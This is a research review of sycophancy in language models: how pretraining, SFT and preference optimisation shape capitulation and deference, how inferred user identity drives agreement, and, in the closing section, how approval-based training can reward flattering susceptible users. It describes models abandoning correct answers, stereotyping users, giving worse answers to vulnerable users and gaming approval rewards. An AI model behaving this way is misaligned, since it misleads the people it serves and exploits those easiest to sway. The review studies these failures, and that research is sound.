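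This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. The highest-scoring datasets were full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly detect cheerfulness. Counting examples also assumes that a model learns from each example in the same way in both stages, whereas in preference optimisation it learns from the contrast between two responses. The results also do not fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Frontier models that had already been trained on preferences wrote much of the SFT data, so an open model could pick up the effects of that training by imitation.

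### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy in much finer detail, at 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 models. In one of their 240 moral scenarios, someone puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then replies, and the model gives a second verdict.

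Suppose the first answer was "wrong" and the user replies that they are fairly confident it was acceptable. Capitulation is the extra chance that the model abandons its first answer because of this pressure. To measure it, the researchers subtract the chance that the model changes its answer after a neutral remark:

$$\text{capitulation}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

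Here *r* is the first answer ("wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another), and flip is the probability that the second answer differs from it. The neutral remark matters because models change their answers after it too. After its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed 46% of its answers when the user only mentioned having looked at the question again that evening.

Deference is how far the second verdict follows the user's stated view, whatever the first answer was:

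$$\text{deference}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\big[P(r,\text{wrong})-P(r,\text{acceptable})\big]$$

where $P(r,s)$ is the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" when the first answer was *r* and the user said *s*. In the OLMo 3 7B base model, deference was 0.42. The model was therefore 84 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong when the user called it wrong than when the user called it acceptable. Its capitulation was 0.54.

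Both behaviours usually appeared before post-training, but at different times in different models. OLMo 3 7B's capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after its developers added instruction data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised its capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, capitulation changed by a median of only 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others.

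Base models poorly predict which questions their released versions yield on most. For each checkpoint, Huang and Cai measured how far pressure moved the model on each of the 240 scenarios, then tested how well those measurements predicted the released model's. They first accounted for answers that the checkpoint tended to abandon even without pressure. The base model's measurements reduced the remaining prediction error by a median of only 3%. For Tülu 3 8B, measurements from the checkpoint after preference optimisation reduced it by 85%, compared with 19% for the best prediction from a different assistant built on the same base.

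Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were both built from Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut scenario, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of abandoning its answer from 0.12 to 0.94, and the Meta assistant's from 0.49 to 0.60. Post-training had evidently made the two vulnerable on different questions.

A base model can learn from ordinary text that people in conversation often adopt each other's views, which would give it a general tendency to yield. Post-training then changes which answers the model holds firmly and which kinds of objection it accepts. This would explain why the average tendency to yield can stay almost the same while the questions on which the model yields change. However, Huang and Cai did not isolate the cause, and the pattern they traced is only part of what determines where a model yields. For a typical model, the tendency to abandon an answer without pressure explained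 about 71% of the variation across moral questions in how much a stated opinion moved it.

### Are base models really sycophantic?

Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about capitulation. They tested 13 checkpoints from five training histories on multiple-choice questions, and separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the user moved it. Firmness is the model's lead for its own answer over the one the user suggests:

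$$\text{gap}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the user's answer 25%, a gap of 0.7. A tuned model gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 1 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, although the user's opinion had the same weight in both.

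Post-training made the typical gap 2 to 20 times larger. Tuned models therefore changed their answers less often when the question included a suggestion, even though the suggestion's push was no smaller. This may also explain why SycEval scores fell between the base and SFT checkpoints, since SFT could make a model less likely to change its answer without making it less responsive to the user.

Every base model showed some deference to a suggestion in the question. The three base models that could take part in the conversation test mostly did not capitulate. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", they abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness. Every tuned checkpoint, starting with SFT, capitulated more often than its base model.

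The disagreement with Huang and Cai probably has several causes. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection to a correct answer that the model itself had given. Huang and Cai wrote the first answer for the model, which may have had no tendency to keep it, and their main measure of capitulation used an opinion that named the other verdict. Naming another answer makes a large difference. In Yao and colleagues' conversation test, it led tuned models to change their answers to 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

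The base models also differed. OLMo 3's capitulation rose when its developers added instruction data, before they released the base model. Yao and colleagues tested the older OLMo 2 and had to leave its base model out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to questions, including a user's guess, an irrelevant fact and wrongly answered examples. In four of five model families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as the tuned model. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as the tuned one. Similar contamination may explain this, since Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter its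 pretraining data and write some of it.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning largely creates this weakness, which is hard to reconcile with the deference that Yao and colleagues found in several of the same base models. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues compared the number of answers each model switched, counting only those it got right without the cue. The prompt was in the tuned model's format, and a base model that struggled with it would have had fewer correct answers to switch. Using probes, Gupta and colleagues also found some trace of the cue in base models' activations, most clearly when the cue was a user's guess.

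### A preference stage that more than doubled capitulation

The best evidence that preference optimisation increases sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The SFT checkpoint abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR.

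The DPO data showed little sign of this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A language model used to grade the data labelled 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues attribute the increase to a preference for agreement in the data, but these data contained no such preference.

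The cause seems to be the models that wrote the responses. For half of the dataset, OLMo's developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write all the preferred responses and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write all the rejected ones. They assumed the larger model's answers would be better and did not ask anyone to compare them. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. DPO trains a model to become more like the one that wrote the preferred responses and less like the one that wrote the rejected ones, apparently even in habits that no single response reveals.

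Blank and colleagues tested this explanation directly. Training on only these pairs produced a capitulation rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses were the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers, and predicted each trained model's capitulation rate from

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the capitulation rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses. This ratio explained 76% of the variation. The contrast between the responses was important, because ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase.

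Blank and colleagues used a probe to find the training examples most likely to cause capitulation, but filtering out 60,000 of them barely reduced it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had more success by changing the training method instead of the data. They penalised the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when it learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and this reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

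The experiment with swapped labels is stronger causal evidence than any comparison of released checkpoints, because only the direction of the preference changed. It shows that preference optimisation can cause sycophancy even without human preferences for flattery. Automated judges may also cause it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a language model as judge. Grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about three percentage points more undue agreement than instructions that played them down, though the researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect.

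### Why the same model can give different results

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised capitulation by 3 points, while Blank and colleagues found a 20-point increase in the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. The difficulty of the tests probably explains much of this difference. In SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 wrote objections that escalated from simple disagreement to detailed arguments and appeals to sources. The SFT checkpoint already capitulated 60.5% of the time, so it was probably already abandoning most of the answers that DPO might have weakened. Blank and colleagues used short objections on questions the model could answer, so the SFT checkpoint usually kept its answer, which left much more room for an increase.

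The studies agree more on whether capitulation rises or falls when they test the same recipe. Both groups found that it rose at the DPO stage for OLMo 3 and fell for Tülu 3, and Yao and colleagues also found a fall for Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had GPT choose between responses from many models, so the models that wrote the preferred responses are less likely to differ greatly and consistently from those that wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled there as well.

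The measured effect of training on sycophancy also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B's standard assistant capitulated somewhat less than its base model, while Blank and colleagues found more capitulation after DPO than at the SFT checkpoint. These results are compatible because a model can become much firmer during SFT and then lose part of that firmness during DPO.

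### What the timing says about user models

Most of these tests cannot show whether training makes a model infer more about its users, because the user states an opinion or objects outright. The Perez questions are a partial exception, because the user gives a biography and the model may have to infer what such a person would think. Testing whether inferred attributes affect sycophancy requires separate experiments in which the user never states a view.

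Even before post-training, models take some account of who is speaking. When Yao and colleagues varied who made the suggestion, every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Ten such comparisons, across different speakers and wordings, came out the same way in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training often increased the differences between speakers but rarely reversed them, much as tuning amplified the attention heads in Llama 3.1 that carry a user's opinion.

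Capitulation may involve even less user modelling. When the user named another answer, the tuned OLMo 2 models gave up every one of their most confident answers. A model that treated the objection as evidence would give up its least confident answers first and keep its most confident ones. A simple habit of accepting corrections would produce the observed behaviour even if the model represented only that the user disagrees.

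Comparing the stages also doesn't isolate a cause, because each stage changes the data, the training objective and the amount of training together. Huang and Cai's method could be adapted to study user modelling more directly. Their lists record the questions on which a model yields to one anonymous user. Researchers could instead keep the question fixed, vary the user, and list the people to whom each checkpoint yields most. If that list also formed during post-training, it would be much better evidence that training changes how a model treats different people.

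## Whether sycophancy depends on what the model infers about the user

A model's inferences about the user seem to contribute most to sycophancy on political questions and in personal advice. They matter least for questions of fact, where models treat a user's claim much like anyone else's.

### Three routes to agreement

Suppose a user asks which US First Lady had a springer spaniel called Millie. The answer is Barbara Bush. If the user adds that they think it was Laura Bush, and the model agrees, it has copied an opinion stated in the prompt without having to infer it.

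A model may withdraw a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", even though the user hasn't suggested another answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a change of answer under this kind of challenge as sycophancy only if the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one, because giving up a wrong answer is a useful correction.

A model can also agree with an opinion it has inferred from who the user seems to be. If a user mentions a hunting trip and then asks whether gun laws are too strict, the model may guess that the user thinks they are and lean that way. Unlike agreeing with a stated opinion, this requires a user model that goes beyond the words of the prompt. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps: the model associates a group with a stance, attributes that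 stance to the user, and moves its answer towards it.

Many benchmarks don't separate inferring a user's views from copying an opinion the user has stated. For example, Yang and colleagues describe the Perez biographies as also stating an opinion, so a model can get a high score just by copying that opinion.

### How much of an effect passes through an inference

A cue about the user may change an answer by changing what the model infers about the user, or in some other way. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) defines the total effect: a user's background affects the response if changing only the background changes the probabilities of the possible responses. Mediation analysis splits that total into two parts:

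$$\underbrace{a(1,1)-a(0,0)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{a(1,1)-a(1,0)}_{\text{through the inference}}+\underbrace{a(1,0)-a(0,0)}_{\text{by other paths}}$$

Here $a(c,m)$ is the chance that the model endorses some claim. The value of $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The value of $m$ is 1 if the model infers what it would infer with the cue, and 0 if it infers what it would infer without the cue.

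In this example with invented numbers, the cue is a user's remark about a hunting trip, and the claim is that a tax cut would pay for itself. The model infers that the user is conservative in 70% of conversations with the remark and 20% of those without it. Without the remark, it endorses the claim 60% of the time when it infers that the user is conservative and 30% of the time otherwise. With the remark, both rates are 5 percentage points higher, perhaps because hunting and tax cuts often appear in the same texts.

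- With no remark, the model endorses the claim 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36% of the time, which is $a(0,0)$.
- With the remark but the old inference, it does so 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 35 = 41% of the time, which is $a(1,0)$.
- With the remark and the new inference, it does so 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35 = 56% of the time, which is $a(1,1)$.

The total effect is 20 points, of which 15 pass through the inference about the user and 5 do not.

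Researchers cannot observe $a(1,0)$ in ordinary use, because the remark changes what the model infers about the user. They can try to produce it by leaving the remark in the prompt and steering the model's internal state back to what it would have been without the remark. But steering usually changes other things too, which makes the result less reliable.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped demographic hints, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap", and then asked the models to recommend five films. Hints associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints associated with white users changed none. In the layers that carried the effect, a larger difference between a model's internal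 states with and without the hints usually went with a larger change in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that difference from three of the models often suppressed the effect better than telling them to ignore demographics.

This is good evidence that the effect passes through an internal signal that researchers can find and remove. But the signal contains every difference between the two conversations, including their wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depends on what the model infers about the user's identity.

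### Telling the model who is asking

Researchers can make the inference easier by stating the user's identity and leaving the model to infer their opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. This second shift may have been smaller because the share was already high.

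Törnberg and Schimmel also tried to measure what the models inferred about the asker. On 30 of the questions, they had the models predict which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. They usually described the unidentified asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-leaning scores in standard audits are partly an attempt to please an imagined academic.

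The shift for conservatives is convincing evidence that models adapt to opinions the user hasn't stated. The explanation of the default answers is weaker. A model with no information about the asker might assume that the asker wants the answer the model considers right. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor changed their answers very little, but this would happen whether they already assumed it or auditors had no effect on them.

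Fu and colleagues compared how a user's stated identity and stated opinion affect a model's responses. They gave 13 models short news reports on policy and asked for an opinion. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, and others gave a first-person opinion but no identity. Three language models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows how much further right the responses were with a right-leaning identity or opinion than with a left-leaning one.

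| Model | Identity alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the presumed views of the user's group, but away from opinions that users stated. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to the user's identity tended to respond least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. If one general tendency to agree produced both effects, the correlation should be positive. A benchmark that used only stated opinions would make Kimi look much less sycophantic than it is.

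The identity effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. The descriptions included each group's politics, so the model had little to infer. The prompt also said that the analysis was for a user with this background, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to tailor it. The scores are also imprecise, since the judges' average correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 responses.

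### Weaker cues and stereotypes

Users rarely state their political group, so how models respond to hints matters more. *Reading Between the Prompts* used templates to build 14,000 conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some simulated users never described themselves, but mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup. By the end of these conversations, a probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

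The models almost never stated these inferences when the user asked directly. But when a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes could also override what users had said. When users stated their gender and then mentioned hobbies or traits associated with another gender, the probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time in Llama.

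Steering the models towards the stated identity largely corrected this. The user's stated group became the most probable one in at least 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed when users had stated nothing, and the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So researchers can replace a wrong inference with a right one more easily than they can stop the model from making any inference. However, all these answers were about the user's own identity, and these experiments did not test whether the model agreed with the user.

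Another difficulty is that cues for the same group can have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that some cues lead models to infer a user's race far more often than others, and that OLMo 2 inferred that users were white from essentially all implicit cues. Cues also introduce other features of language. A study that used only one kind of cue could therefore overstate or understate the role of inferred race.

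A model that correctly infers a user's group can still get the user's opinions wrong. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' answers to 55 questions about values with those of 1,000 World Values Survey participants. When the prompt included a person's demographics, five of the models matched that person's answers better, but the answers also moved towards what was typical of the person's group. For 83% of people, Qwen2.5 72B's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the group would be closer than the person about half the time.

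Much of this is sensible guessing, since someone who knows only a person's demographics will usually make smaller errors by guessing close to the group's typical answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because demographics pulled Qwen2.5 7B's answers towards the group for 69% of people while making it less accurate. GPT-5.1's answers were pulled towards the group for 81% of people when it read a list of demographics, and for 32% when it read a conversation instead. These were answers about values, not sycophantic answers. Still, a model that tries to agree with an opinion inferred from demographics will often agree with something the user doesn't believe.

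What a model infers about a user may also affect the accuracy of its answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model tested gave somewhat worse answers to users with less education or weaker English, and the gap was largest for users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may unintentionally reward less accurate answers to such users.

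But weak English could lower the quality of an answer without the model inferring anything about the user. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on about 191,000 variants of real writing requests. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, and the least fluent requests received substantially worse responses. This could be a direct effect of the wording or the result of an inference about the user. Separating the two would require varying the user's stated education while keeping the wording of the request fixed, and then varying the wording for the same stated education.

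### Long conversations and stored profiles

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, which gives them more to infer from. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot, averaging 90 requests per student. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

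The table shows the rate with no earlier conversation, followed by the change in percentage points when the prompt included other material. The unrelated conversations were synthetic and contained nothing about the user.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | User's conversations | Profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
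| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

Profiles also raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but neither the profile nor the user's conversations changed it significantly for GPT-5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and likewise found that memory may increase sycophancy.

Much of the evidence suggests that these increases had causes other than knowledge of the user. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated conversations had nearly the same effect as the user's own. How accurately a model had inferred the user's personality made no significant difference to how often it sided with them. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused much of the increase.

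The results were different for political explanations. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible policy on topics such as immigration, and each student rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanation reflected their own views. Giving the models the student's conversations made no significant difference to the average rating. But ratings were higher when the model could describe the student's politics accurately. The difference between a very accurate description and none at all was about a quarter to half a point.

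That is what one would expect if the effect depends on an inferred opinion, but it is only a correlation. Students whose politics were easy to infer may have stated their opinions in earlier conversations, and the models could then have copied those opinions from the record.

### What the model assumes the user wants

A user model can include a guess about what the user wants from the conversation, as well as who they are and what they think. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind each message. When users asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation".

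To test whether such assumptions affect the answers, Cheng and colleagues had models rate how much each user wanted emotional support, information, practical help and so on. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states of two Llama models, then used the probes' directions to steer the models. The advice became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help. Steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on answers to factual questions.

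This is the best evidence that a model's beliefs about the user contribute to sycophancy, at least in advice. Directions trained on sycophancy itself also reduced it, but they lowered a measure of response quality by more than half, while the directions for assumptions about the user lowered it by about 10% at most. Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions for assumptions might capture features of language that accompany an assumption.

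The models' assumptions about what people want may suit messages written to a person better than messages written to an assistant. Cheng and colleagues showed participants messages that sought validation indirectly. Participants expected emotional support or reassurance in response to 94% of the messages when they were addressed to another person, but only 58% when they were addressed to an AI system. If a model learned from conversations between humans what people want, it would overestimate how often its users want comfort. A more accurate user model would then make it less sycophantic.

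### When deference is reasonable

A model can move towards a user's opinion without being sycophantic, because people often know things and their opinions are evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell a reasonable update from excessive deference without knowing the right answer.

They ask a model for the probability of an outcome *X*, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and for the probability of some piece of evidence *E* if *X* is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to *X* after learning *E*:

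$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \text{not }X)\,\big(1-P(X)\big)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 50% chance to a deal, and a 60% chance to a friendly email if there will be a deal and 30% if there won't. Given the email, its estimate for the deal should rise to 67%. If it says 90% when the user predicts a deal, its estimate is 23 percentage points higher than its own probabilities support.

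Atwell and colleagues also compare the user's opinion with the same opinion from someone else. The model gives its probability three times: with the evidence alone, after reading that a named third party believes *X*, and after reading "I believe" *X*. The extra effect of the user is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{other}}}{1-p_{\text{other}}}$$

where the two probabilities are those the model gives after the user's opinion and after the third party's. The table shows average shifts across three tasks: predicting how conversations end, judging moral actions, and judging what is acceptable in different cultures.

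| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect if it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 0.62 would raise a probability of 50% to 65%, while a shift of 0.07 would raise it to less than 52%. Every model gave an opinion more weight when the user held it, but most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion. The extra weight is hard to justify in these tasks, where the user has no obvious special knowledge, but it could be reasonable when users describe their own symptoms or marriage.

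The comparison with Bayes' rule is harder to interpret because the calculation leaves out the user's opinion. Any movement towards the user beyond what *E* supports therefore counts as error, even if the opinion deserves some weight. When a model's estimate was already too high by its own numbers, the user's agreement increased the average error by 0.03 to 0.21. When the estimate was too low, agreement reduced the error by 0.09 to 0.36. This difference arises mostly because agreement raises the estimate in both cases. It still shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of sycophancy, since a model can improve its answer by deferring to the user for no good reason.

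Training can reduce the user's extra influence, but not always in the intended way. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the user's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because the model became more deferential to third parties. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

### The case for a general tendency

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts has little to do with the user. They see it as a failure of a useful general process by which models revise their answers when the prompt contains new information. They gave four frontier models questions the models could answer correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

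The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed claims from users more often than claims from neutral third parties, but followed claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than those from users. They also followed a source more as its stated record of accuracy improved. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source, whereas a model disposed mainly to please the user would have sided with the user.

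In another test, the models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against a deliberate attempt to win approval, but a habit of agreement that approval once rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer. The models were also told that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user.

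Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights in two smaller models that supported sycophancy. Setting 1,000 of these to zero, about one in ten million of a model's weights, made the models much less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact. It also made them less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

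Work on steering gives mixed support to the idea of a single tendency. Steering with the directions that Yang and colleagues used to score training data could make each model more or less sycophantic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that the direction it studied represents agreement in general, because steering against it could also reduce agreement with true statements. But the model's rate of sycophantic agreement varied with the prompt's framing, from 93% when it was casual to 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was expert.

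Other studies have found no single internal mechanism that controls sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that controlled whether the models yielded to objections, and describes earlier work that separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made directions for roles such as "skeptic" reduced sycophancy about as well as directions built for that purpose.

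Even finding a reliable agreement direction wouldn't rule out a role for the user model. A model might infer that a user is conservative, infer the answer a conservative would prefer, and only then activate a general representation of agreement. Steering at that last step would stop the sycophancy whatever had caused it. To rule out a role for the inference about the user, researchers would have to remove it and show that the answer stayed the same.

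The general account therefore explains most sycophancy about facts, although models also give the user some extra weight, which varies greatly between models. It probably also explains most cases where a model gives in to a bare challenge, because the model can infer little about a user from an objection alone. It explains sycophancy in personal advice and politics much less well. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that sycophancy about facts shares a mechanism with flattering feedback or validating advice, and Fu and colleagues' negative correlation is hard to reconcile with a single tendency. But the clearest political results come from users who stated their politics, while the best evidence on subtle hints concerns films and stories. It is still unknown how often models infer a user's opinion from ordinary conversation and then agree with it.

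## How training on approval can single out susceptible users

Training on approval can reward a model for using what it infers about the user, even where this harms the user. A susceptible user is someone who can be led to approve of a response that harms them. If users rate their own conversations, susceptible users may prefer a response that everyone else would reject, and a model that can tell the two groups apart would then get higher ratings by treating them differently. Researchers have produced this behaviour in simulations without much difficulty. Nobody seems to have shown it in a released product, although OpenAI withdrew a model that training on user ratings had probably made more sycophantic.

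### The incentive

Suppose that training rewards responses users like, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each text *x*, which includes the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user, training looks for the response probabilities π that maximise

$$J=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\left[\bar r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

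The first term in the brackets is the expected reward for response *y*, and the second is the penalty. A larger β means a stronger penalty.

The reward depends on who gives the rating, but the model sees only the text. What counts is therefore the average over the types of user, *z*, who might have written it:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,r(y,z)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise *J*. This means that $\bar r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ must be the same for every response, which gives

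$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\bar r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is Shapira and colleagues' formula for RLHF, with the reward averaged over types of user and 1/β in place of their β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) proves the same result for each prompt and notes that the algorithms developers use only approximate it.

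The user's type affects the result only through $p(z\mid x)$, the chance that a text like this comes from a user of that type. This chance is a fact about the users, not a belief of the model. But a model rarely sees the same text twice, so it can approach the best policy only if its internal state already separates texts by the kind of person who wrote them. Pretraining rewards this separation. Training on approval could therefore teach the model to exploit susceptible users without improving its inferences, by attaching a new response to a distinction that the base model already makes.

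### When it pays to flatter

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible to harmful flattery and reward it with +1, the other 98% punish it with −1, and everyone scores an honest answer 0. If *q* is the chance that the user is susceptible, flattery has an expected reward of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. When nothing in the text hints at which kind of user is writing, *q* is 0.02 and the expected reward is −0.96. Flattery has a higher expected reward than honesty only when something in the text raises *q* above one half.

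Bayes' rule shows how strong the cue must be:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times L=\frac{L}{49},\qquad L=\frac{p(\text{cue}\mid\text{susceptible})}{p(\text{cue}\mid\text{not susceptible})}$$

The likelihood ratio *L* has to exceed 49, so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. Few single remarks are such strong evidence, but several cues together can be. A cue that is ten times as common among susceptible users raises *q* only to 17%, but two such cues, if independent within each group, raise it to 67%.

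The size of the effect also depends on the starting model and on β. If the starting model flatters 1% of the time and β is 0.1, training leaves the rate at 1% where *q* is 50%, but raises it to 7% where *q* is 60% and to 97% where *q* is 90%. With no cue, the rate falls below one in a million, so the trained model would seem more honest than the starting model to almost everybody.

The better a model can infer who is susceptible, the more users it can exploit to increase its expected reward. Suppose a model combines all the hints in a text into a single score, and the scores of susceptible users and other users form bell curves of equal width, with susceptible users scoring higher on average. For 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are susceptible, the table shows how many the model could flatter to increase its expected reward. The first column gives the chance that a random susceptible user scores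 higher than a random other user.

| Accuracy of the score | Susceptible users flattered | Other users flattered |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 92% | 344 | 158 |
| 98.3% | 1,161 | 253 |
| 99.8% | 1,696 | 145 |

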